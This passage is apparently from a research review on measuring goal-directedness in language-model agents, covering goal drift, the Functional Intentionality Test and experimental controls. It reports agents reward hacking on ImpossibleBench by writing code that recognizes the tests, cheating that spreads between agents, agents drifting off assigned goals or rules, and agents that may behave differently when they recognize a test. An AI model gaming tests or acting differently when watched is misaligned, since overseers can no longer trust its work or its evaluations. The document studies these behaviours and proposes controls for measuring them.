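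The models' goal-directedness did not always match their skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to order, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the plan-and-execute task but scored very high because they did about as well as expected from their skills. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of blocks fell down and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

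One alternative explanation is that models perform worse as the record of their work grows. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the record cannot fully explain the shortfall. Training may also have taught models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with careful measurement. A low score would then show that a model pursues the goal in the prompt weakly, but not that it lacks goals.

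The shortfall might also be a habit copied from people, who rarely measure anything four times. A tester could check this by doubling the error in the readings. An agent that measures to learn the height would need four times as many readings for the same accuracy, while an agent with a fixed habit would take the same number as before.

The researchers varied the value of the outcome. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. This resembles outcome devaluation, and the model responded as a goal-directed system should. But a model that imitated people would respond the same way, because people make less effort when told their work doesn't matter.

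Later work measures a similar gap outside the block world. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) compares models' basic skills with their use of those skills in simulated banking tasks. Basic skills only partly explained the models' performance, and differences between models remained.

### Goal drift as a test of persistence

An agent at work may run for much longer than it takes to stack five blocks, while people and documents push it toward other goals. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with prompts to either maximize profits or minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. No stock served both goals. During the run, the agents received emails and news articles that contained arguments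 for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

The drift score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent puts into the right stocks falls under this pressure. If the share falls from 80 percent to 60 percent, drift is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 simulated quarters. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the agents to ignore everything else, greatly reduced drift.

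A low drift score is limited evidence of goal pursuit because an agent can get one by repeating itself. Under steady pressure, the right action each quarter is to buy the same kind of stock as before. Arike and colleagues therefore also told agents to pursue profits first, as a means to reducing emissions, and then to switch to reducing emissions directly. After 16 quarters of pursuing profits, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially even without any pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

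To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated word, keeping the record the same length. Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced only the agent's own earlier messages with nonsense, drift rose with the number of such messages. Agents may therefore be repeating patterns in their own record, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

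Models from 2025 did much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 quarters in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini drifted further. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal.

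Having an agent take over a run that has already drifted tests persistence in its original sense, with the inherited drift as the disturbance. To detect recovery, Menon and colleagues score the agent's holdings at each moment. Suppose an agent with equal quarterly budgets buys the wrong stocks for five quarters, then sells them and buys the right ones for five. If prices don't change, this score ends at 0 because the agent has recovered completely, while the cumulative score from the earlier study still gives a drift of 0.33.

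In another experiment, the researchers replaced the goal in the prompt with its opposite after 15 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one, as did the version of Claude that reasons before it acts. A test that scored persistence toward the old goal would have given the highest scores to the models that did not switch.

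Whether models recover from inherited drift also depends on the setting. Most recovered in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients first. The researchers suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

A model can also abandon a prompted goal in favor of something it learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and twelve programming jobs in a row. One rule favored speed over security by forbidding the agent to recheck users' login credentials, while comments in the code favored security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth job. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed. A tester could equally well describe this as weak persistence toward the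 rule or strong persistence toward security.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed criterion for goal drift. An agent may change course because it has received new information, which is what its users want, or because it has misread their intentions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can also commit too early to a course that is consistent but wrong. A tester can allow for this by writing down beforehand which information would justify a change, then supplying such information in some runs and irrelevant information in others.

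Agents also sometimes stop before finishing their work. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a certain number of items and had a separate program check whether they had found enough distinct, valid ones. On jobs made up of many small units, agents completed none of the tasks with standard control software and 25 to 50 percent with software that kept a list of unfinished work. The score therefore measures the model and its software together, so a tester who changes the software should report a new score.

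A high score is not always desirable, and in October 2026 OpenAI suggested that over-persistence might explain some of its agents' misconduct.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, include persistence in a broader grade. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on five properties:

- Purpose is behavior organized around a stable objective.
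- Foresight is anticipation of later consequences.
- Volition is acting without a prompt.
- Temporal commitment is keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence is a consistent fit between the system's steps, its ends and its explanations.

The overall score is the average of the five. A system that scores below 1.0 is at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. The proposed test materials include planning problems, tasks that require several tools, and trials in which the tester disturbs the system.

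Courts infer a person's intent from conduct, and Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* extends that approach to software. The higher a system's level on the test, the more closely humans should supervise it. Chiappetta and Mahari give a score of about 3.0 to a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight, and they suggest requiring a lawyer to approve its key clauses.

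Averaging hides differences that matter for supervision. A system that scores 3 on all five properties averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 0 for volition and 4, 4, 4 and 3 on the other four, although the second never acts unprompted. Small disagreements between scorers can also change a system's level, since lowering a single 3 to a 2 reduces the average to 2.8 and moves the system down to level 2.

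The test also doesn't correct for ability, so a system that uses all its limited forecasting skill may still score low on foresight. A system that faithfully imitated a careful lawyer would get the same score as the lawyer. That may be acceptable when deciding how much to supervise the system, since a harmful clause does the same damage whether the system copied it or chose it for its effects.

Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed the test but have not yet validated it or shown that different scorers agree. They warn that a system might display more intentional structure in a test than in use.

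### A blocked route and copied cheating

One of Arghal and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing variety of means. In some of their grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key first. It succeeded in every run. But the prompt explained the key and the door, and the door was locked from the start, so the model never had to replace a route it had been using. A stricter test would let the model use an open doorway in several trials and then lock the door.

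Programming problems offer a more revealing way to block an agent's route to a goal. In ImpossibleBench, each problem has a test that requires a wrong answer, so correct code cannot pass. An agent can report the fault, or it can cheat, for example by writing code that recognizes the test and returns the wrong answer. Cheating shows variety of means if the agent's goal is to pass the tests, but it is a failure if the goal is to follow the user's instructions, which forbid cheating.

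Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used these problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent after seeing only honest work.

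The agents might have been copying their peers or learning from the record what the system rewards. Their weights stayed the same, so any learning took place within the conversation. Several experiments varied what the agents saw.

| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| An empty record | 6% |
| No cheat, only a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
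| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 14% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat without the mark, but with the sentence about acceptance | 88% |
| The same cheat with the mark, but without the sentence | 81% |
| A cheat that the system accepted until an audit reversed this and penalized its author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

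Copying cannot explain the second and third rows, because those agents had no cheat to copy. They had only learned that passing the visible tests mattered, or that honest code failed those tests. Reward does not easily explain the last two rows, where copying the cheat would probably lead to a rejection or a penalty.

Cheating may spread partly because a cheat shows other agents how to pass the tests. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they could see that a cheat worked even if it wasn't marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was marked as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. But knowing a method is only useful to an agent that is already inclined to pass the tests. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat provides both a method and a kind of permission.

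Other results support the idea that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. When an honest agent posted a warning, 20 percent of its teammates still cheated if the earlier cheat was unmarked, but 82 percent did if it was marked as accepted. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. Agents copied the cheat in all 84 cases when it was recorded as a teammate's work, but in 72 of 84 when it was recorded as their own, so the presence of a peer also had some effect.

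The evidence suggests that the agents use the record to judge what works and what the system allows, rather than copying whatever their peers do. This doesn't show that they maximize acceptance, because people also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it, and a model trained on human text could reproduce that pattern.

To find out whether an agent follows the majority or seeks acceptance, a tester could show it five teammates whose cheats the system rejected and one whose report of the fault the system accepted. The agent would cheat if it follows the majority and report the fault if it seeks acceptance. In a further trial, the tester could announce that hidden tests will now decide acceptance. Cheating on the visible test would then gain nothing, so an agent that kept cheating would be acting from habit or imitation.

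The carryover to new problems looks somewhat like habit. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, which had an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. The carryover therefore depended mostly on having the earlier conversation in context.

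Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a cheat that would be accepted. Vaid doubts that the model lacked the skill to cheat, since it had identified the fault each time, and suggests that differences in training may partly explain the result.

### Confounds and their controls

Besides differences in skill, four features of language-model agents can produce misleading scores. Each calls for its own control.

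| Confound | Control | Sign of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal exists only in the prompt | Reword the goal, then reverse it | Behavior changes with the wording, or stays the same after the reversal |
| The agent is playing a character | Vary the role and the goal separately | Behavior follows the role |
| The agent recognizes the test | Run matching trials with and without signs of a test | Behavior differs between them |
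| The test design is in the training data | Put the same problem in an unfamiliar form | Performance or preferences change |

*MetaAct* (2026) shows how to carry out the control for prompted goals. It tested guards, which are software rules that block some of an agent's actions. Rewording the agent's goal in four ways changed none of the guards' decisions over 715 actions, while changing the goal's meaning led to 22 additional blocks. The experiment did not test the agent's own choices, but a tester could use the same rewordings to check whether those choices change.

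Testers need this control even if they ask the agent what its goal is. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes a goal that appears somewhere in an agent's recent record from one that is active when the agent acts, and argues that most behavioral tests check only recall. Testers should therefore score the agent's actions and use its statements as a supplement. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, actions and statements agreed fairly well, since models that drifted more from their goal also misstated it more often.

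The fund's agents were also playing the role of a portfolio manager at a firm called Apex Capital. An agent that gives up profits after reading about polluted groundwater may be portraying a manager with a conscience, much as agents in survival simulations may be imitating characters in danger. To separate the effects of role and goal, a tester can run all four combinations of two roles, manager and environmental campaigner, and two goals, profits and low emissions. If changing the goal shifts 70 percent of the budget and changing the role shifts 10 percent, the agent is mostly following the goal. This control cannot rule out role-playing entirely, because an obedient assistant is also a role that a model learns in training.

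Some agents recognize that they are being tested. Menon and colleagues saw this in a few transcripts and suggest that such agents might follow the latest instruction to seem flexible. Excluding those runs is not enough, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Saebo and colleagues made their tests more realistic by using an existing coding tool and ordinary programming jobs. A tester could also add an obvious sign of a test to half of the runs. If the sign doesn't change the results, recognition is less likely to explain them, although the agent might have recognized the test in both halves.

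A model can learn misleading associations from its training data, as well as facts about an experiment. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from games that keys mean progress. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar object would test this explanation.

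Controlling for a model's knowledge of the experiment requires Schulz and Scheuber's told copy, a copy of the model that reads about the training instead of going through it. Changing the surface details also helps, because later models may have read about the investment fund and the faulty programming tests. A tester could replace carbon emissions with water use in the fund scenario, or write new programming problems whose tests have a different kind of fault.
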